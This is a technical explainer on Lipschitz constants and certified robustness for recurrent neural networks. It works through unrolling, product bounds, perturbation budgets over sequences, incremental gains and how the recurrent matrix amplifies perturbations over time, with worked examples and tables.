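# Lipschitz constants of recurrent neural networks across time steps

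## What does a Lipschitz constant say about a network's robustness?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as speech, sensor readings or words, one element at a time. Its only record of earlier elements is a vector of numbers called the hidden state. Engineers use these networks for speech recognition and other streaming data, and to model physical systems inside controllers. State-space language models such as Mamba also work recurrently. They carry a fixed-size state forward instead of going back over the whole text for each new word.

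A very small change of input can change a recurrent network's answer, as it can with other neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. In a recurrent network, an altered element keeps affecting the hidden state long after its own time step. The Lipschitz constant is a number that limits how far the output can move for a given change of input. Most of the theory around it comes from feedforward networks, where a signal passes once through a fixed series of layers. Most research on verifying robustness still concerns these networks, according to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025).

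### The recurrent update and its unrolling

A plain recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one:

h_t = φ(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_{t-1} is the hidden state from the previous step. The recurrent matrix W_h multiplies the previous state, the input matrix W_x multiplies the new input, and b is the bias vector, which is constant. The activation φ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately, such as tanh or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear readout, y_t = W_y h_t + c, turns the state into an output. In a classifier, y_t contains one score per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

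W_h, W_x and b are the same at every step. Writing out three steps from a starting state h_0, with a single output at the end, gives:

h_1 = φ(W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b)

h_2 = φ(W_h h_1 + W_x x_2 + b)

h_3 = φ(W_h h_2 + W_x x_3 + b)

y = W_y h_3 + c

These four lines describe a feedforward network with three hidden layers, except that the layers share their weights and each receives a new piece of input. Rewriting a recurrent network this way is called unrolling. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses this form, with the output taken at the last step. A change to x_1 passes through W_x once and W_h twice before reaching y, while a change to x_3 does not pass through W_h at all.

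### Lipschitz constants, norms and slopes

Write f for the whole map from input to output. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, here the ordinary Euclidean length, and a different choice of length gives a different L. If L is 10, an input change of length 0.1 can move the output by at most 1.

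That is the global constant, because the inequality has to hold everywhere. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines the local constant by the same inequality, with x and x′ restricted to a stated region, such as a ball around one input. The two constants can differ greatly. The function tanh has a global constant of 1, which is its slope at zero, but between 3 and 4 its slope never exceeds 0.01. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformer language models, has only local constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that its bound grows with the size of the input, so no finite L covers all inputs. A plain recurrent network with a standard activation, run for a fixed number of steps, always has a finite global constant.

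The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in one application. The spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, sets the long-run growth rate of the matrix's powers. It is never larger than the spectral norm and can be much smaller. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) doubles the length of the vector (0, 1), and its spectral norm is 2. But both its eigenvalues are zero, and applying it twice sends every vector to zero. Both numbers matter for a recurrent network because the recurrent weight matrix W_h acts at every step, whereas only the norm matters for a feedforward layer, whose matrix acts once.

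An activation function is slope-restricted if its slope between any two points lies in a fixed interval. Xu and Sivaranjani give the interval [0, 1] for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. This is wider than necessary for the sigmoid, because Luo and colleagues prove that its slope never exceeds 1/4, correcting an older figure of 1.

The upper end of the interval shows that the activation never amplifies a difference. The lower end helps tighten the bound on L. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example f(x) = φ(3x) − φ(2x). If the slope of φ could be anything from −1 to 1, the two terms might reinforce each other and L could reach 5. With slopes between 0 and 1, the two terms never change f in the same direction, so L is at most 3. Semidefinite bounds, which began with LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants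 for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab and colleagues, 2019), get much of their accuracy from this restriction on the slopes.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose a classifier's logit for its top class c exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m, and its logit vector, as a function of the input, has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L. Adding a perturbation δ to the input then changes the logit vector by a vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖.

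For another class j to overtake c, the difference between their logits has to fall by at least m. That difference changes by Δ_c − Δ_j. For a Δ of given length, the change is largest when the whole movement goes into these two entries in equal and opposite amounts, one down by a and the other up by a. The vector Δ then has length √2 a and the gap closes by 2a, which is √2 times the length. So the gap can shrink by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and the label cannot change as long as

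‖δ‖ < m / (√2 L)

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) stated the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. With m = 3 and L = 10, the radius m/(√2 L) is 3/14.14, or about 0.21. No perturbation shorter than that can change the answer, however it is designed. Luo and colleagues generalize this to other norms, replacing the factor √2 with 2^(1−1/p). If the perturbation limit applies to each input entry separately (p = ∞), the radius is m/(2L), with L measured in that norm.

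A radius of this kind certifies that the network's answer is stable within it. Once L is known, computing the radius takes one run of the network, because the margin can be calculated from the logits. The certificate does not guarantee that the answer is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong at x is certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The radius is also only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently, so a small radius may mean that the network is fragile at x or just that the bound is loose.

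A classifier's margin alone is a poor measure of its robustness. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. One is a standard ResNet-56 with a margin of 10.2. The other is built so that L is at most 1, and its certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds, by the formula above, to a margin of about 0.34. The ResNet's margin is about thirty times as large, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the ResNet's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100.

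### Computing the constant exactly

The certificate requires a value for L, which nobody can compute exactly for most networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with just two layers of weights, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the activations. Each ReLU neuron has slope 0 or 1 depending on the input, and L is the largest stretching factor over all the on-off patterns that inputs can produce. A network with n hidden neurons may have as many as 2^n such patterns. The proof reduces a known NP-hard problem, maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, to computing L.

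Even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that for two other common norms it is hard to come within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the hardness of exact computation to every p-norm and asked whether networks with few inputs are easier. They are, to a limited extent. One can compute the constant by listing all the regions on which the network is linear, which takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) time for ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons per layer. Under a standard conjecture about exponential running times, no algorithm is essentially faster. If d stays constant and the number of layers grows, the problem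 is still NP-hard. Restricting the architecture also helps only in part. For input-convex networks, whose output is a convex function of the input, Froese and colleagues found a polynomial-time method in one norm, but *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) shows that computing the exact Euclidean constant is intractable even for the simplest of these networks.

These theorems about feedforward networks also apply to recurrent ones. A recurrent network with a linear readout, run for a single step from a fixed h_0, is a two-layer network. A recurrent network can also reproduce a deeper feedforward network if its hidden state holds the neurons of all the hidden layers, W_h feeds each layer's block into the next, and the readout uses the last block after as many steps as there are hidden layers. The hardness that comes with depth therefore also comes with sequence length.

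In practice people use an upper bound in place of L. A bound that is too high shrinks the certified radius but keeps the guarantee valid, whereas an estimate below L invalidates the guarantee. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, commonly causes this error. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L and too large a radius. They also report that Tobler and colleagues, while formally verifying a certifier, found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an established method. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST handwritten-digit test set at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

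### The product bound and its slack

The simplest upper bound follows from the definition. If one function stretches differences by at most a factor A and a second by at most B, then applying one after the other stretches them by at most AB. A linear layer contributes its spectral norm, the bias cancels when two outputs are subtracted, and a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid contributes at most 1. For a feedforward network with weight matrices W_1 to W_K this gives

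L ≤ ‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖ … ‖W_K‖

Three layers with norms 2, 3 and 1.5 have a Lipschitz bound of 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. In the unrolled example, the bound for the path from x_1 to y is ‖W_y‖ ‖W_h‖² ‖W_x‖, and over T steps the exponent on ‖W_h‖ is T − 1.

The bound is valid and takes little compute to calculate, but it is usually far too high for ordinary trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux measured how far it exceeds the true constant on small ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. Two inputs are few enough for a grid search to approximate the true constant closely. They also tested SeqLip, their refinement, which bounds the layers in consecutive pairs.

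| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increased from four to ten layers, the measured constant rose less than threefold, while the product bound rose almost 600-fold. At ten layers the bound is more than a thousand times too high, so any radius computed from it is too small by the same factor.

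Scaman and Virmaux attribute much of the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant to misalignment between layers. A matrix stretches inputs by its full factor only along one direction, its leading right singular vector, and maps them to another direction. The product bound is exact only if each layer's output direction, after the activation, aligns with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In wide networks with random directions and one dominant direction per layer, each activation makes the bound about π times looser, so the bound for five layers of weights is nearly 100 times too high. This figure is idealised, because trained layers are not independent of each other. In an unrolled network, the successive recurrent layers all use the same matrix W_h, so the looseness depends on how well W_h's output direction aligns with the input direction it stretches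 most.

Kuang and colleagues list further reasons why the product bound can exceed the true constant. First, some neurons may never switch on. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), the product bound is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. Second, the bound doesn't depend on the biases, which determine whether neurons reach their steepest slopes at the same input or at different ones. Third, multiplying one ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. But once that number is large, the product bound usually grows in proportion to it, so rescaling can make the bound arbitrarily large.

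That last kind of slack can be removed. On a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Kuang and colleagues started from a product bound of 26.78. A semidefinite method lowered it to 17.88 in nearly five minutes, while searching only for better scalings lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

How loose the product bound is depends heavily on how the network was trained. The published slack, from a factor of 100 to more than 10^20, comes from networks whose training put no limit on the bound. Kuang and colleagues trained feedforward networks with the product bound as a constraint. They replaced ReLU with an activation that returns the cosine and sine of each input, so that no neuron can go dead. For most of the limits on L they tried, these classifiers reached a lower loss than networks built with four more elaborate methods. These results challenge the usual conclusion that the product bound is useless.

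## Which sensitivity is meant when the input is a sequence?

A feedforward classifier maps one input vector to one output vector, so for given norms it has a single global Lipschitz constant. A recurrent network has an initial state h_0, T inputs and up to T outputs, so its Lipschitz constant is ambiguous until four choices settle it:

- **Output:** the change in the last output only, or in all outputs together.
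- **Perturbation:** a change at one step, a change at every step up to a limit per step, or a change anywhere up to a limit on its total size.
- **Initial state:** the same h_0 in both runs, or a different one.
- **Length:** a bound for one value of T, or one bound for all values.

### A scalar example

The recurrence h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t, with output y_t = h_t, is simple enough to work out every version by hand. Its state is a single number, it has no activation, and the number a takes the place of the recurrent matrix. Unrolling it gives

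h_T = a^T h_0 + a^(T−1) x_1 + … + a x_{T−1} + x_T

so an input from k steps ago enters the state with weight a^k. Suppose for now that h_0 is fixed, only the last output matters and a lies between 0 and 1.

If only x_t changes, the constant is a^(T−t). With a = 0.9 and T = 100, a change to the last input reaches the output at full size, while a change to the first shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size.

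Now let every input change, by amounts δ_1 to δ_T, with a limit on the total Euclidean size √(δ_1² + … + δ_T²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the output moves most when each δ_t is proportional to its weight a^(T−t). The constant is the length of the vector of weights:

√(1 + a² + … + a^(2(T−1))) = √((1 − a^(2T)) / (1 − a²))

The worst perturbation is therefore concentrated on the most recent steps. Trained networks can show the same pattern. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer used gradient ascent to search for the input pairs to which stable tanh networks were most sensitive. In the worst pair they plot for 100 steps, the two inputs are identical at first and diverge only near the end.

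With a limit on each step instead, so that every |δ_t| is at most ε, the worst perturbation uses the full ε at every step with the same sign. The constant is then the plain sum of the weights:

1 + a + … + a^(T−1) = (1 − a^T) / (1 − a)

At a = 0.9 and T = 100, the constant is about 2.3 for the total budget and 10 for the per-step budget. At a = 1, every weight is 1, so the two constants are √T = 10 and T = 100.

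Part of the difference arises because a perturbation of size ε at each of T steps has a total size of √T ε. Multiplying the total-budget constant by √T therefore always gives an upper bound on the per-step constant. At a = 1 this bound is exact, since 10 × 10 = 100. At a = 0.9 it gives 23 instead of the true value of 10, because spreading a perturbation evenly over all steps is far from the worst case for a given total budget.

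### All outputs, and the incremental gain

Changing x_1 alone changes the outputs from step 1 onward by 1, a, a² and so on times the change in x_1. At a = 1 and T = 100, the last output changes by the same amount as x_1, but the Euclidean norm of the change in the whole output sequence is 10 times as large.

If all inputs can change, with a limit on the Euclidean norm of the combined change, the Lipschitz constant from the whole input to the whole output is the spectral norm of the matrix that maps one sequence to the other. At a = 1 each output is a running sum of the inputs, so this matrix has ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above. *Factorization Norms and Hereditary Discrepancy* (2014) gives its singular values exactly, and the largest is 1/(2 sin(π/(4T + 2))), or about 64 for T = 100. Changing every x_t by 0.1, a perturbation of norm 1, nearly reaches this maximum because it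 moves the outputs by 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, a change of norm about 58.

| Inputs that change | Outputs measured | Constant at a = 0.9 | Constant at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | Last | 0.00003 | 1 |
| Last only | Last | 1 | 1 |
| All, total budget | Last | 2.3 | 10 |
| All, per-step budget | Last | 10 | 100 |
| First only | All | 2.3 | 10 |
| All, total budget | All | 9.7 | 64 |

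(All values are for T = 100 and a fixed h_0.)

The Lipschitz constant for all outputs together is never below the constant for any single output. Hamelbeck and Schiffer measure only the last output, and argue that counting all outputs can understate sensitivity. In their two-step example, the inputs change by (4, 3) and the outputs by (5, 0). The ratio of the Euclidean norms is 5/5 = 1, although the first output changed by 5/4 = 1.25 times the change in the only input that could affect it. But this is the ratio for one pair of sequences, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio over all pairs. If the second input is left unchanged, the input changes are (4, 0), the first output still changes by 5, and the ratio is at least 1.25. The all-outputs constant can, however, be much too high as a bound on a single output, such as 9.7 instead of 2.3.

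The incremental gain extends the all-outputs constant to every length. Write Δx_t and Δy_t for the differences between two runs at step t. Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *BoBDeLaN*, say that a network has incremental gain at most γ if

√(‖Δy_1‖² + … + ‖Δy_T‖²) ≤ γ √(‖Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δx_T‖²)

for every length T, every pair of input sequences and every initial state that the two runs share. Engineers can build networks with a γ chosen in advance. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, call such a network γ-Lipschitz.

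An incremental gain compares the difference between the outputs of two runs with the difference between their inputs, while an ordinary gain compares the size of one output with the size of its input. The two agree for linear systems, but a nonlinear system can have a finite ordinary gain and no finite incremental gain. For example, the map y = x sin x has an ordinary gain of 1 because |y| never exceeds |x|, but it has no finite incremental gain because its slope is unbounded. Robustness concerns the difference between a clean run and a perturbed one, which only the incremental gain bounds.

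For the scalar recurrence with a below 1, the incremental gain is 1/(1 − a). At a = 0.9 the gain is 10, and the all-outputs constant is already 9.7 at T = 100. At a = 1 the all-outputs constant is finite at each length but grows roughly as 0.64 T, so no finite gain exists. A constant for one length can therefore be much too small for longer sequences. With a = 1.1, the per-step constant for the last output is about 16 at T = 10 and about 138,000 at T = 100.

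### The initial state

Many definitions fix the initial state. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026), for example, bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from the whole input sequence to the whole output sequence for runs that start from zero. Fixing the initial state suits a network that always starts from the same state, but not a model predictive controller, which plans by simulating the system ahead and frequently restarts its model from an estimated state that may be wrong.

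Hamelbeck and Schiffer therefore put h_0 and all the inputs into one total budget. For the scalar recurrence, this adds the weight a^T to the vector. At a = 0.9, the constant for a single step rises from 1 to √(1 + 0.81), about 1.35, but after 100 steps the increase is negligible. Errors in the initial state also matter most on short sequences in their trained networks.

A joint budget has the disadvantage that it adds quantities in different units. If the same recurrence stores its state at twice the scale and halves it at the output, the map from inputs to outputs stays the same. But an error of 1 in the stored state now has half the effect, so the joint constant changes. Schulze and colleagues keep the two influences apart:

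(1/γ) ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ ‖Δx‖² + d(h_0, h_0′)

Here ‖Δy‖ and ‖Δx‖ are the total sizes from the previous inequality, and d depends only on the two initial states. d is zero when those states are equal and does not grow with sequence length, which requires the effect of the initial states to fade over time. In the scalar recurrence, an initial difference of 1 changes the outputs by a, a², a³, …. The squares of these changes sum to at most about 4.3 when a = 0.9, but when a = 1 their sum equals the number of steps.

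Published constants for the same network can therefore differ widely. For the scalar recurrence with a = 1 and T = 100, Hamelbeck and Schiffer's definition gives √101 (about 10.05), Yoshino and colleagues' gives 64, and Barbara and colleagues' gives no finite value.

### Matching the constant to the threat

If a sensor glitch corrupts one reading, the relevant constant is the one for a change at that step, or the largest of the single-step constants if the faulty step is unknown. Persistent sensor noise affects every reading, usually within a known tolerance, so the relevant constant is the one for a per-step budget. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, treat the two cases separately for networks that estimate a battery's charge and a turbine engine's remaining life. They limit the noise to a percentage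 of each reading and apply it at either one step or all of them.

A total budget is unsuitable for persistent noise. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints*, note that such disturbances can have infinite energy, meaning the sum of their squares grows without limit. If the noise is at most 0.1 per step and a = 0.9, the per-step constant bounds the output's movement by 1, however long the sequence. The total-budget constant of 2.3 gives a bound of 2.3 after 100 steps and 23 after 10,000, because the total size of the noise can keep growing.

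Control theorists name these constants using "energy" for the total Euclidean size of a sequence and "peak" for its largest size at any one step. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time*, define the energy-to-energy, energy-to-peak and peak-to-peak gains. For the scalar recurrence over all lengths, these are 1/(1 − a), 1/√(1 − a²) and 1/(1 − a), respectively. The energy-to-peak gain suits disturbances that die out, such as a short burst of interference, while the peak-to-peak gain suits noise that never stops when the output must stay within a limit at every step.

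An incremental gain can still bound the effect of persistent noise, but only on average over time. Schulze and colleagues study a robot arm whose network infers the effect of an unknown load from past joint positions, velocities and torques. For sinusoidal noise in these measurements, they divide the total sizes by the square root of the number of steps to bound the root-mean-square error of the network's output. The error can exceed this bound at individual steps.

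A per-step budget also suits word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language network, if an attacker can alter all of them. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) allows a change of up to ε in every entry of every embedding. The norm within a step matters, as well as how the steps are combined. With 100 entries per embedding and ε = 0.03, each embedding can move by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.3.

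Zhang and colleagues prove that robustness against changes to all words implies robustness against a change to any one word, but not the reverse. They trained plain recurrent networks on the RT text-classification data with two certified methods that consider one altered word at a time. Both networks classified about 76% of the unaltered texts correctly. When an attack could change every embedding with ε = 0.03, their accuracy fell to 2.21% and 0.60%. A network with ordinary training scored 6.25% under the same attack, so protection against single changes did not help against simultaneous ones. Training against changes to all words raised accuracy under attack to 61.37%, while accuracy on unaltered text fell from 75% to about 68%. LSTMs, a gated type of recurrent network, were less fragile, but the one-word methods did not help them either. Their accuracy under attack was 30.11% and 23.21%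 with those methods and 30.32% with ordinary training.

### Insertions, deletions and changed words

All the constants above compare two sequences step by step, so they apply only when both have the same length. If a sensor drops a reading, the difference x − x′ is undefined. Padding the shorter sequence makes the lengths equal but can produce a very large distance. For example, if 100 readings alternate between 0 and 1, deleting the first and adding one at the end to continue the pattern changes every entry by 1, which gives a total distance of 10. At a = 0.9, the total-budget constant bounds the change in the last output by 23 and the per-step constant bounds it by 10, but the actual change is about 0.53.

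Inserting an element into a recurrent network's input sequence resembles an error in the hidden state, because the runs with and without the insertion then process the same remaining inputs from different states. In the scalar recurrence, inserting a value z after step s changes the last output by a^(T−s) |z − (1 − a) h_s|. If the influence of old states fades, so does the influence of old insertions, but bounding the effect requires limits on z and h_s, which a Lipschitz constant does not provide.

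Another approach is to measure changes to the input by Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derive a Lipschitz constant G for the margin in this distance, so a margin of m certifies the answer against up to m/G edits. On the AG-News data, their classifier was correct and certified for 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Their proof covers convolutional classifiers, in which each unit processes only a short window of the text, and does not extend to recurrent networks. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies sequence classifiers against edits without a Lipschitz constant. It uses randomized smoothing, which bases the prediction on many copies of the input with randomly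 deleted elements.

Replacing one word with another keeps the sequence length the same, so a Lipschitz constant can cover the change if it is measured as a distance between embeddings. If the replacement moves the embedding at step t by a distance r, the output moves by at most r times the constant for that step. This bound is useful only if the embeddings of the possible replacements are close together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that if any word can replace any other at any position, a box around the possible embeddings contains every sentence of that length, and verification becomes impossible. Earlier methods therefore allow only a small set of synonyms for each word. Certificates for small embedding changes, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, do not cover synonyms whose embeddings lie outside the certified region.

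## How does the recurrent matrix carry a perturbation through time?

After a change to an input enters the hidden state, every later step multiplies it by the recurrent matrix W_h and passes the result through an activation that can shrink the change but never enlarge it. The output's sensitivity to an early input therefore depends on a long product in which W_h appears once for each later step.

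### The Jacobian product

The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which turns a very small change of input into the resulting change of output. For a single recurrent step, the chain rule gives two Jacobians, one for the previous state and one for the new input:

∂h_t/∂h_{t−1} = D_t W_h

∂h_t/∂x_t = D_t W_x

D_t is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation for each neuron at step t. For ReLU, the entry is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For tanh it is 1 when the neuron's total input is zero, and about 0.07 when that total is 2. Multiplying the one-step Jacobians gives the effect of x_t on the final state:

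∂h_T/∂x_t = D_T W_h D_{T−1} W_h … D_{t+1} W_h D_t W_x

W_h appears T − t times in this product. Training fixes W_h and W_x, but the slopes in each D depend on all the inputs up to that step, so the Jacobian varies with the input sequence. The Lipschitz constant for a change to x_t alone is the largest spectral norm of the product over all sequences. For this result, Scaman and Virmaux cite Rademacher's theorem, which also covers functions with kinks, such as ReLU. If all the inputs can change, with a limit on the total change, the T Jacobians are placed side by side in one wide matrix, and the constant is the largest spectral norm of that matrix over all sequences.

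### The bound, one step at a time

An upper bound that holds for changes of any size doesn't need derivatives. Take two runs of the network and write Δ for the difference between them. The bias cancels and the activation cannot enlarge a difference, so

‖Δh_t‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖ ‖Δh_{t−1}‖ + ‖W_x‖ ‖Δx_t‖

Using this inequality for step 1 and then for step 2 gives

‖Δh_2‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖² ‖Δh_0‖ + ‖W_h‖ ‖W_x‖ ‖Δx_1‖ + ‖W_x‖ ‖Δx_2‖

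Every further step multiplies the existing terms by ‖W_h‖ and adds one term for the new input. By induction, after T steps,

‖Δh_T‖ ≤ ‖W_h‖^T ‖Δh_0‖ + ‖W_h‖^(T−1) ‖W_x‖ ‖Δx_1‖ + … + ‖W_h‖ ‖W_x‖ ‖Δx_{T−1}‖ + ‖W_x‖ ‖Δx_T‖

A change at step t thus has weight ‖W_h‖^(T−t) ‖W_x‖, which the readout multiplies by ‖W_y‖. Apart from the fixed factors ‖W_x‖ and ‖W_y‖, the weights are those of the scalar recurrence with ‖W_h‖ in place of a. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 1/4, so for a sigmoid network ‖W_h‖/4 and ‖W_x‖/4 can replace ‖W_h‖ and ‖W_x‖.

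Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, apply the same induction to any recurrent update that shrinks state differences by a factor λ below 1 and enlarges input differences by at most κ. If no single input changes by more than ε, the state changes by at most κε/(1 − λ), however long the sequence. Because their robot classifies its surroundings from a series of partial views, they extend the bound to the class probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits. They take softmax's Lipschitz constant to be 1/√m for m classes, but Luo and colleagues prove that it is 1/2, so 1/√m is too small when there are more than four classes. Softmax approaches the value 1/2 as the probabilities of two classes approach 1/2, however many other classes there are. For the ten classes of MNIST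 digits, which Liu and colleagues use as a test, the certified radius is 1.58 times as large as the proof justifies. Replacing 1/√m with 1/2 repairs the theorem.

### How fast the bound grows

The table gives the bound on how much the output can change per unit of input change, for ‖W_x‖ = ‖W_y‖ = 1 and a fixed initial state. Where every input changes, the same size limit applies to the input change at each step.

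| ‖W_h‖ | Inputs that change | T = 10 | T = 100 | T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | First only | 0.39 | 0.00003 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.9 | Every step | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.0 | First only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | Every step | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.1 | First only | 2.4 | 12,500 | 2.2 × 10⁴¹ |
| 1.1 | Every step | 16 | 138,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴² |

An error in the initial state is multiplied by W_h one more time than a change to x_1 is, so at ‖W_h‖ = 1.1 and T = 100 its factor is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

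For a classifier with a margin of 3, these factors give very different certified radii. At ‖W_h‖ = 0.9, the label stays the same if the input changes by up to 0.21 at every step, for sequences of any length. At 1.0, the radius is 0.021 for 100 steps and 0.0021 for 1,000. At 1.1, it is only 0.000015 for 100 steps, which is too small to be useful in practice.

Ordinary training tends to produce networks that aren't guaranteed to shrink a perturbation at each step. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a network stable if its update shrinks every difference between states by a fixed factor below 1. A plain tanh network is stable whenever ‖W_h‖ is below 1. They trained unconstrained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs to predict words, characters and musical notes, and to label the words of airline queries, and every network came out unstable.

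With tanh, the hidden state cannot actually move by a factor of 10⁴¹, because each entry stays between −1 and 1. Two states of a 64-neuron network are never more than 16 apart. *On Generalization Bounds of a Family of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and Zhao, 2019) uses this cap to bound the gap between a network's error on its training data and on new data. Its bound grows roughly as the square root of the sequence length, whereas an earlier bound grew exponentially once ‖W_h‖ exceeded 1. The cap helps much less with robustness, because the Lipschitz constant is a ratio and small perturbations can grow a great deal before they reach the cap. At ‖W_h‖ = 1.1 and T = 100, with changes at every step, the cap of 16 improves on the Lipschitz bound only when the changes exceed about 0.0001 per step.

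### Why feedforward bounds do not transfer directly

A recurrent network unrolled over a fixed number of steps is a feedforward network, so any feedforward bound is valid for it. But the unrolled network gains a layer with each time step, so a bound computed for 100 steps does not cover step 101. This matters for a speech recogniser or a controller, which may run for longer than planned.

If ‖W_h‖ is below 1, the network's effective depth is finite. Miller and Hardt prove that for any chosen tolerance there is a k such that the network's state stays within that tolerance of the state it would have if it had started from zero and read only the last k inputs. For a tolerance of 0.01 and inputs that each contribute at most 1 to the state, their formula gives k = 66 when ‖W_h‖ = 0.9 and k = 917 when ‖W_h‖ = 0.99. A feedforward network with k layers could compute this approximation.

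Weight sharing also compounds any error in ‖W_h‖ across time steps. Underestimating ‖W_h‖ by 1% makes the bound for x_1 about 2.7 times too small at 100 steps and more than 20,000 times too small at 1,000. Stopping the power method too early is therefore riskier than in a feedforward network, where an error in one layer's norm affects the product only once.

Another difference is that inputs enter at every layer. For feedforward networks with branches, Luo and colleagues multiply the constants along each path from input to output, then add the results. If the whole sequence counts as one input, the unrolled network has one path per time step, and this rule gives ‖W_x‖ times the plain sum 1 + ‖W_h‖ + … + ‖W_h‖^(T−1). As in the scalar recurrence, this sum is right when the input change is limited at each step but too high when the total change is limited, because each path carries a different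 part of the input and the total limit applies to all the parts together.

The initial state is an additional input that a feedforward network doesn't have. It enters before the first layer and passes through W_h at every step.

### When the growth is real

The norm bound is the product bound applied to the unrolled network. That bound can be loose at great depth, but for some recurrent matrices the 10⁴¹ in the table is the true value.

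Take a network with two ReLU neurons and no bias, where W_x is the identity matrix and W_h has rows (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). If all inputs are positive, both neurons stay on and every slope is 1. W_h has spectral norm 1.1 and maps (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1). Raising both entries of x_1 by 0.1 therefore raises both entries of the state by 0.1 at step 1, 0.11 at step 2 and 0.121 at step 3. By step 100, the difference is about 1,250 in each entry. This equals the norm bound, so no smaller bound is valid for this network.

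The bound is exact here because W_h is symmetric. The direction that a symmetric matrix stretches most is an eigenvector, so the stretched vector stays on the same line and the next step stretches it by the same factor. With unit slopes, the norm of the k-th power is therefore exactly ‖W_h‖^k. The slopes of tanh are all 1 when the inputs and the initial state are zero. The Jacobian of h_T with respect to x_1 then has norm 1.1^(T−1), so the global Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than that.

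For other matrices, the bound can be far too large. If W_h has rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), its square is zero. The bound for a change to x_1 at T = 100 is then 2^99 times ‖W_x‖, but the change is gone by step 3. The activations cannot prevent this, because they only rescale each entry. Scaman and Virmaux's factor of π for random directions also applies to a wide recurrent matrix of norm 3 that stretches only one random direction and sends it to another. Each step after the first then multiplies a perturbation by at most 3/π, or about 0.95, so the perturbation fades while the bound triples at every step. Good and bad alignments can average out over the layers of a feedforward network, but a recurrent network repeats the alignment of W_h at every step, so the bound may be exact at every length or too large by a factor that grows exponentially.

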